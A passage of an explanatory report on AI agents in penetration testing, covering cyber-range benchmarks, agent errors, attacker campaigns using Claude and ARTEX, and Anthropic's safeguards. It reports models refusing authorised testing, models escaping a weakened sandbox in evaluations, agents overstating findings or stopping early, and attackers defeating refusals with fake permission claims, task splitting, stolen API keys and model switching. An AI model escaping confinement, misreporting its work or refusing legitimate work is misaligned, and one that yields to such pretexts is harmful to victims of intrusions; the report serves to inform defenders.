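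| Bottom professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

Three more agents found nothing. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still exploring the network. Lin and colleagues left out PentestGPT because they considered it only semi-autonomous at the time.

The scoring favours difficult attacks, whereas penetration testers normally look first for flaws that are easy to exploit. This had little effect on the rank of the mixed version of ARTEMIS, which would still have come second if findings were scored on seriousness alone, and third by number of valid findings.

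The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional, but it beat only five of the ten people. The version that beat nine cost $59 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the university employee who monitored the network or the researcher who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, though no agent went out of scope.

Ten hours is short for a penetration test, and a longer one might favour people, who kept submitting findings throughout their time. The university's IT staff knew about the study and let through some actions that they would normally have blocked. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, so luck could also have changed its ranking by several places.

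Contest results for 2025 models are similar. Anthropic entered Claude in hacking competitions designed mainly for people, where it often placed in the top quarter but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

### AISI's simulated networks

Models have improved a lot since then. AISI measures this with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps. NIST, the US standards agency, says a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. NIST found that the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps.

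AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a route for the model to discover. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
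|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The results for the two older ranges date from May 2026, and AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions, which is far stronger evidence than Sonnet 4.5's two in five.

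The models started on a Kali machine without any login details for the company's network. AISI told them to gain administrator control of the research computers, but not how to do it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Sonnet 4.5 had relied on a flaw it already knew, so the models differed from it in their approach as well as their success rate.

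Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real company network:

- A router error gave the models access to protected internal services that AISI had meant them to reach only by breaking into other machines first.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team watching for intruders.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
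- The systems lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards.

But unlike most networks, this one had no forgotten old systems and no real users, both of which often give an attacker a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

There is no human result for Zero Energy. Some news coverage compared the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to complete a test with the time taken to create it.

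AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra is unlikely to perform as well when connected to Kali. A typical run used 73 million tokens over 15 hours, and a tester who had to approve every command would struggle to supervise it in one sitting.

### How good are the newest Claude models?

Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a good guide to Claude's abilities. Anthropic replaced it with Sonnet 4.6 and then, in June 2026, with Sonnet 5. Anthropic called Sonnet 5 its most capable Sonnet model but ranked it below the company's larger models. AISI has not yet published results for any Claude model on Zero Energy, so the late-2026 evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own tests.

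Those tests put the Mythos models ahead of the rest. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was better at security work than Opus 4.8 but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it found. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost every security test. In November, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, according to Help Net Security. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

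Most testers can't use Mythos, because Anthropic requires organisations to apply for access. For many Kali users the relevant results are those of Opus 4.8, which takes over when the public Fable 5.2 blocks a penetration-testing request. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists scores on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios from the security firm Irregular:

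| Model | Scenario runs completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |

Opus 4.8 completed about one run in six on this test. A tester might still get much more from it, because a person can correct a mistake that would end an unattended run.

Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

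The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more serious flaws in April and May 2026 than before. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing power. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mythos Preview found only one genuine flaw, a minor one, in curl, a widely used download program that many people and AI tools had already checked.

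These projects mostly gave the model a program's source code. A Kali user usually examines running systems from outside, where the hard part is working out what is there. In an exercise closer to a client's own security review, AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for mistakes in the setup of a test copy of AISI's research platform. AISI reported finding and fixing several real problems. People and models worked together, as in the Kali guide, so the exercise does not show how many problems either would have found alone.

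### Does mcp-kali-server add skill or only access?

Specialised tools can make a weak model much more capable. In the 2025 study, models carried out multi-stage attacks on nine of the ten simulated networks when they used Incalmo, a toolkit that handled the technical details so that the model only had to plan. Without it, the best result came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which stole a single file.

mcp-kali-server does much less than Incalmo. It only runs commands and returns their text, so the model still has to choose the options, interpret the output and carry what it has learned to the next step. Sonnet 4.5's test with a plain command line on Kali is therefore a fair guide to what the package allows, although nobody seems to have compared the two directly. The package may even make some work harder, since its time limits can interrupt a long scan and each call starts a new shell.

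Incalmo's success also depended on the networks, because its developers had built some of its tools for those scenarios. Anthropic noted that a threat to real networks would require new tools. Incalmo found nothing on the university network because its fixed sequence of tasks left it stuck at the exploration stage. A command line is harder for a model to use well, but it doesn't restrict the model to situations that a programmer foresaw.

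The software that organises an agent's work seems to matter more than wrappers for individual programs. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the same GPT-5 model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. ARTEMIS keeps a task list and notes, divides the work among sub-agents and checks findings, but it does not give the model any extra security knowledge.

This organisation made almost no difference on Cybench, a set of short hacking exercises. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, and the researchers attribute the gap to chance. Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in CyAgent, up from 35% for Sonnet 4, so upgrading the model helped more on short tasks than changing the framework.

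Testers would therefore probably gain more from spending money on a newer model, or on an agent that manages long jobs, than on another set of wrapped tools. PentestGPT's developers, for example, now hand the work to general-purpose coding agents. The Astra models' success in Zero Energy, where they made tools they lacked, suggests that ready-made wrappers will matter even less for the strongest models.

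Wrappers can still help the tester supervising the model, even if they don't help the model find more flaws. They can reduce typing errors, return results in a consistent form, and show the tester a short list of arguments to approve.

### What mistakes do models make?

The clearest measurements are of **false positives**. On the university network, 69 of the professionals' 71 reports were valid (97%), compared with 27 of the agents' 41 (66%). ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

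Newer models seem to do better, partly because they can build a working attack to check that a flaw is real. But four of Mythos Preview's five reports to curl were wrong, though the maintainers remarked that there weren't many false positives. Epoch AI thinks a lower rate of false positives may be one of Mythos Preview's main practical benefits, because people spend less time checking its findings. A Kali user can ask Claude for evidence of each flaw and repeat the decisive check by hand.

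Missed findings are harder to count, because nobody knows how many flaws a real network has. The ten professionals together found 49 different flaws on the university network, while the best agent found nine. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a Windows machine that they could control through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, missed the flaw and reported only minor problems with that page.

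The agent's reliance on text also helped it once, when both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that modern browsers could not open. Every professional who tried had given up. Most flaws were each found by only one or two professionals, so a client may benefit from having both a person and a model look for them.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each flaw at least once, but succeeded in only eight of 20 attempts. The researchers concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a flaw than exploiting it. A tester who suspects a particular weakness can make up for this by telling Claude where to look.

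Models can also miss flaws by stopping early. Codex marked its test of the university network complete in less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent did so in just under two hours, although the professionals were still finding flaws late in their ten hours. So a confident closing summary from Claude is weak evidence that it covered the whole scope.

**Loops** occur when a model keeps repeating an approach that has failed. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4 as markedly better than earlier models at changing its approach, but gives no rate. In a supervised session, the tester will see the same command come up for approval repeatedly. On auto-run, a loop can go unnoticed while it costs money and sends traffic to the client's machines.

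**Lost context** affects long tests most. Lin and colleagues found that the simpler agents lost track of the overall task and did only surface-level work, though they did not measure how often. ARTEMIS periodically summarises its progress, clears the conversation and resumes from the summary. PentestGPT uses a task tree for a similar purpose. mcp-kali-server keeps no such record, so a tester should keep a list of the machines in scope and what Claude has checked on each, and paste it into every new conversation.

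**Overstated reports** can mislead a client even when their findings are real, for instance by calling a minor flaw critical or a suspected flaw confirmed. None of these tests measures how often this happens. Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at assessing how serious a flaw is, which implies that older models, including the guide's Sonnet 4.5, need more checking. A report that separates what Claude exploited, what it only detected and what it inferred from a version number shows the client how much evidence supports each finding.

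Crossing a boundary to finish a task would be a serious error in a penetration test. Anthropic measured a related behaviour by giving models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real work harder to predict.

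## Do such setups help attackers, and what do Anthropic's safeguards stop?

AI agents that run ordinary hacking tools have helped criminals and spies break into hundreds of organisations since mid-2025. One of the criminals ran Claude on Kali Linux. No published report seems to describe an attack that used mcp-kali-server, and the package would add little for an attacker who already has an agent. Anthropic's safeguards catch some misuse, but attackers have got past them by posing as authorised testers and stealing other customers' access to Claude. Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

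### Does plain-English control make attacking easier?

Anyone can download Nmap and Metasploit, but using them well has always taken some study. In *Kali Linux meets Claude AI*, Naveen (2026) worries that more people will misuse the tools once they no longer need that study. If Claude supplies the commands, an amateur can probe a badly secured machine almost as easily as a professional.

Naveen also gives the usual reply that Kali and its tools were already free, the AI only translates requests into existing commands, and unauthorised attacks are still crimes. The package fits this view, since it is 56 KB of connecting code and Kali's developers had many similar servers to choose from. Somebody with the skill to follow the Kali guide, which involves creating an SSH key, installing packages and editing a settings file, can probably also run a port scan by hand.

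The reply is convincing about the package but not about the model. Even a free tool takes time and knowledge to use, and a good model reduces both. Claude can also do more than translate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist who used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress. The attack worked on at least four websites.

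Help for attackers can take several forms, and the evidence for each is different:

- making an unskilled person capable of an attack
- making a skilled attacker faster
- letting one person attack many targets

### What have attackers done with AI agents?

The table below covers six attacks. The extortion and espionage cases come from two Anthropic reports, *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), respectively. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, investigated the attack on FortiGate firewalls and described it in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The Mexican case is second-hand, from Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026), which summarises findings by the security companies Gambit and Check Point. The last two cases come from Anthropic's September 2026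 report.

| Attack | Victims | What the AI did | What people did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, mid-2025 | Potentially at least 17 organisations in a month | Looked for ways in, stole logins and data, suggested ransom amounts | One criminal supplied network access and directed the work | Not published |
| Chinese state espionage, September 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | 80–90% of the hands-on work | Chose targets and approved the main steps | Sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection |
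| FortiGate firewalls, January–February 2026 | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | Planned attacks and wrote tools | One person or a small group ran the tools | AWS found the attacker's files on an open server |
| Mexican government, December 2025–February 2026 | Nine agencies | Ran more than 5,000 commands and processed stolen data | One operator changed the AI's start-up instructions | Researchers recovered files from the attacker's servers |
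| European political groups, spring 2026 | At least 14 of 42 targets | Scouted, reviewed code and helped to write attack tools | One activist directed the campaign | Not published |
| Customers of a software company, 2026 | About 200 organisations | Nearly all the work | Affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group set the goals | Not published |

The extortion case most closely resembles the setup in the Kali guide. The criminal ran Claude Code on Kali and gave it a file of standing instructions, including a false story about testing networks under official support contracts. Claude analysed the victims' stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic published the case in August 2025, a month before Kali announced mcp-kali-server. Claude Code can run terminal commands itself, so the criminal did not need such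 a package.

The attackers in the espionage case built their own MCP servers, one of which ran commands on dedicated penetration-testing machines, as mcp-kali-server does. The servers mostly gave Claude access to ordinary open-source scanners and password crackers. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. But Claude also reported stolen logins that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the attackers had to check its results.

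These cases show what attackers can do with an agent, but not how often they do it. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it can see only attacks that use Claude. The count for the FortiGate attack overstates the number of victims because some organisations owned several of the devices.

### ARTEX, a testing tool that criminals adopted

The clearest evidence on ready-made setups comes from ARTEX, an open-source tool for authorised penetration testing that a developer called Autumn-27 released in July 2026. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), the user types a target and a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among AI agents that run existing security tools. It has no model of its own but can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, the Chinese model DeepSeek and several others.

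Attackers were using ARTEX by August. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that some intrusions took under three hours to go from first targeting to privileged access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives figures for four cases:

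- An attacker exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean banks.
- A Chinese state-aligned group tried to enter the systems of more than 2,250 customers downstream of ConnectWise, an IT software company. Investigators have identified at least 162 that it compromised.
- A South Korean gang stole about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. Police arrested seven suspects.
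- A Chinese espionage group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine.

Some news reports overstate the ConnectWise case by treating all 2,250 customers as breached. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) correctly describes them as targets of attempted sign-ins.

Check Point found ten ARTEX installations with accidentally exposed databases, which let its researchers read the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the operator set 292 goals and gave no further prompts. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings, but the campaign earned nothing, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). The agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a service for a successful theft.

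Scanners and attack code were already free before July 2026, but criminals still adopted ARTEX within weeks because it put these tools together conveniently. This weakens the argument that a new interface changes little when the tools behind it are free. But ARTEX does far more than mcp-kali-server, because it plans an attack, runs several agents and tracks their findings.

### Which attackers gain the most?

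Unskilled attackers gain something, but mostly against poorly protected targets. AWS judged the FortiGate attacker to have low to medium skill. Using plans and tools written by AI, the attacker broke into hundreds of firewalls, all through login pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords. Harder attacks mostly failed. The attacker noted running into patched services and closed ports, and could not fix attack code that did not work.

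Cisco's security research group, Talos, found a similar pattern in prompt logs that attackers had left behind. Its report, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. One person with little understanding of programming obtained a basic tool for flooding networks with traffic, but then had to keep persuading the model to repair it. Another, who worked like a junior penetration tester, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, none of which worked.

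Anthropic goes further, writing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Not all of its examples support this. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, but they studied computer engineering and one had interned at a security company. Cisco Talos' sample is skewed toward less skilled attackers, because it includes only people careless enough to leave their logs exposed.

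The two accounts are easier to reconcile if managing agents counts as a skill. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that "orchestration", rather than technical skill, now separated high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. An attacker who can divide a campaign among many agents, keep records between sessions and check the results can do a great deal without being an expert on each target, but installing mcp-kali-server does not provide any of these abilities.

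AI more clearly speeds up the work of skilled attackers. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it whenever it was detected. In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Nobody has timed the same attackers without AI, so the exact time saved is unknown, but in the 2025 espionage case people did minutes of work for every few hours Claude worked.

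The evidence that such setups help attackers is strongest for attacks on many targets. One criminal extorted organisations across several sectors within a month, and another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Most attempts in such campaigns may fail. The espionage group that used ARTEX is known to have breached only about one in 20 of its targets. A rate that low still suits a criminal who will accept any victim, though it is poor for an attacker who needs to breach one particular bank.

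The Kali guide's setup is badly suited to mass attacks because one person approves each command in a single conversation, and the setup keeps no record of a campaign. It could help a beginner try a first attack or save an expert some typing. An attacker who wanted to work on 50 targets at once would do better with ARTEX or a similar tool.

### Has anybody attacked a system with mcp-kali-server?

No published account of such an attack has turned up. This is only modest evidence that nobody has tried. The target sees the traffic from Nmap or another tool, but not the program that started the tool, and investigators who recover an attacker's files do not always list every connector they find.

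HexStrike AI is another AI package in Kali's repositories. The internet-scanning company Censys found it on some of the same machines as ARTEX, an offensive AI tool linked to known attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Censys counted 1,465 machines with an ARTEX console open to the internet, and 155 of them also ran at least one other program that it classes as a threat. HexStrike AI's presence on some of these machines does not prove that anyone used it in an attack, and the copies may not have come from Kali.

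Withdrawing mcp-kali-server would probably achieve little. Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October 2026 because of the attacks, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition are still available. The original version of the Kali package is also public, as is at least one fork, and an agent could quickly write a replacement for such a small program.

### What does Anthropic allow and block?

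Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in 2025, bans breaking into computers and networks but allows people to look for flaws with the owner's consent. An authorised penetration test is therefore a permitted use, and the same commands without permission are grounds for a ban. Anthropic enforces the difference in several ways:

- **Refusals.** Anthropic trains Claude to turn down harmful requests.
- **Automatic detection.** Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, look for signs of cyber misuse. After the extortion case, Anthropic began developing one for that kind of activity.
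- **Investigation and bans.** Staff follow up on alerts, tips from other companies and public reports, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains. The 832 banned accounts date from March 2025 to March 2026.
- **A weaker model.** When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a less capable model, as those of Fable 5.2 still do.
- **Restricted access.** Organisations have to apply to use the Mythos models.

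The setup in the Kali guide does not bypass these safeguards, because the whole session passes through Anthropic's servers, where the classifiers can examine it. But a legitimate test of a client's network can look very much like an attack.

The newest safeguards may be working. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and the attackers it caught had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. But Fable had been on sale for less than three months of that period, and few organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic may also have missed some attacks.

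### How did attackers get past the safeguards?

The simplest method was to claim permission, as the espionage group did when it told Claude that it worked for legitimate security companies and was testing their defences. The group also split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Anthropic detected the operation only because it went on for so long. It then took ten days to work out the operation's full extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

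In the logs that Cisco Talos collected, attackers often got AI models to help by claiming, without proof, to own the target, or by describing the work as a hacking exercise or a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The researchers saw no sophisticated tricks. Some attackers saved the claim in a file that the AI tool loads every time it starts, so they never had to repeat it. The logs cover several companies' models, so they do not show how often Claude in particular complied with such requests.

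Refusals can also come too late. The person who wanted to flood networks with traffic at first said the tool would test a home network. The model objected once it became clear that nearly 2,000 Android TVs were involved, but by then it had written the basic tool.

Bans fail when the attacker uses somebody else's account. Companies that build Claude into their own software pay through API keys, secret codes that identify the customer. The activist who attacked European political groups ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. In each case, Claude's work appeared to come from the key's owner, who also paid for it. Anthropic traced the stolen keys to its customers' systems rather than its own.

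### Do the safeguards turn away honest testers?

Claude Code refused to take part in Lin and colleagues' test of a university network, even though the university had authorised the test. Other agents that used Claude models did the work, so the refusal depended on more than the model. One refusal is little evidence of how often this happens.

Cisco Talos found that the model cooperated throughout with an apparently legitimate researcher in a private bug bounty program. The researcher had given it a detailed list of permitted and forbidden targets, and it helped produce more than 40 findings, each with its own evidence.

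In less clear cases, models asked for a bug bounty page or a written scope before continuing. One agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but would not change anything on a live system, whatever permission the user claimed. This rule is sensible for an unknown user, but it would also obstruct a tester whose client had agreed to such changes.

Sending a request to a weaker model is milder than refusing it, because the tester still gets an answer. But the test may be less thorough, which is harder to notice than a refusal, and finding no vulnerabilities is then weaker evidence that the system is secure. Testers should record which model was used rather than assume it was the one they selected.

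### Can Claude check a claim of permission?

Claude cannot verify from the conversation alone that a user has permission to test a system, because an attacker can type everything that an honest tester would. Even a signed contract is easy to forge. The same problem arises with hacking exercises, which Kali Linux lists among the uses of mcp-kali-server, because attackers describe real targets as exercises to get past refusals.

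A public bug bounty page is better evidence, because Claude can look it up and compare the listed targets with the request. But most penetration tests are private, and the client does not publish the scope. A client could prove its consent by placing a code on its website, as website owners already do to prove that they control a domain. This would not work for an internal network, because thousands of offices use the same internal addresses, so Claude cannot identify a network by them.

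Anthropic can instead check users before the conversation starts, as it does when organisations apply for Mythos. This check can establish that a company does security work and give Anthropic somebody to hold responsible. It does not show that the company has permission to test a particular target, and it does not protect against a criminal who steals the company's API key.

### What happens when an attacker changes models?

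Anthropic's safeguards apply only to Claude, but mcp-kali-server also works with other models, including local ones that no company monitors. If Claude refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can connect a different model to the same Kali machine and tools.

Attackers already use ARTEX this way. Check Point found American models set up on three of the ten exposed installations. IT-Online reports that Check Point saw safeguards intervene only when an operator was using Claude Opus 5.5, and that the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The FBI found that attackers' installations most often used DeepSeek's Flash models, which it attributes to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing.

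Blocking Claude can still make an attack harder if the replacement is less capable. How much harder depends on the gap between the best models and the freely available ones, which are only some months behind. The attacker in the South Korean bank case seems to have wanted both kinds of model. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026), ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek, and the attacker also used Claude Code and xAI's Grok. CrowdStrike, the security company that reported the attacks, found them partly because the attacker had left folders of prompts and session histories open to the internet.
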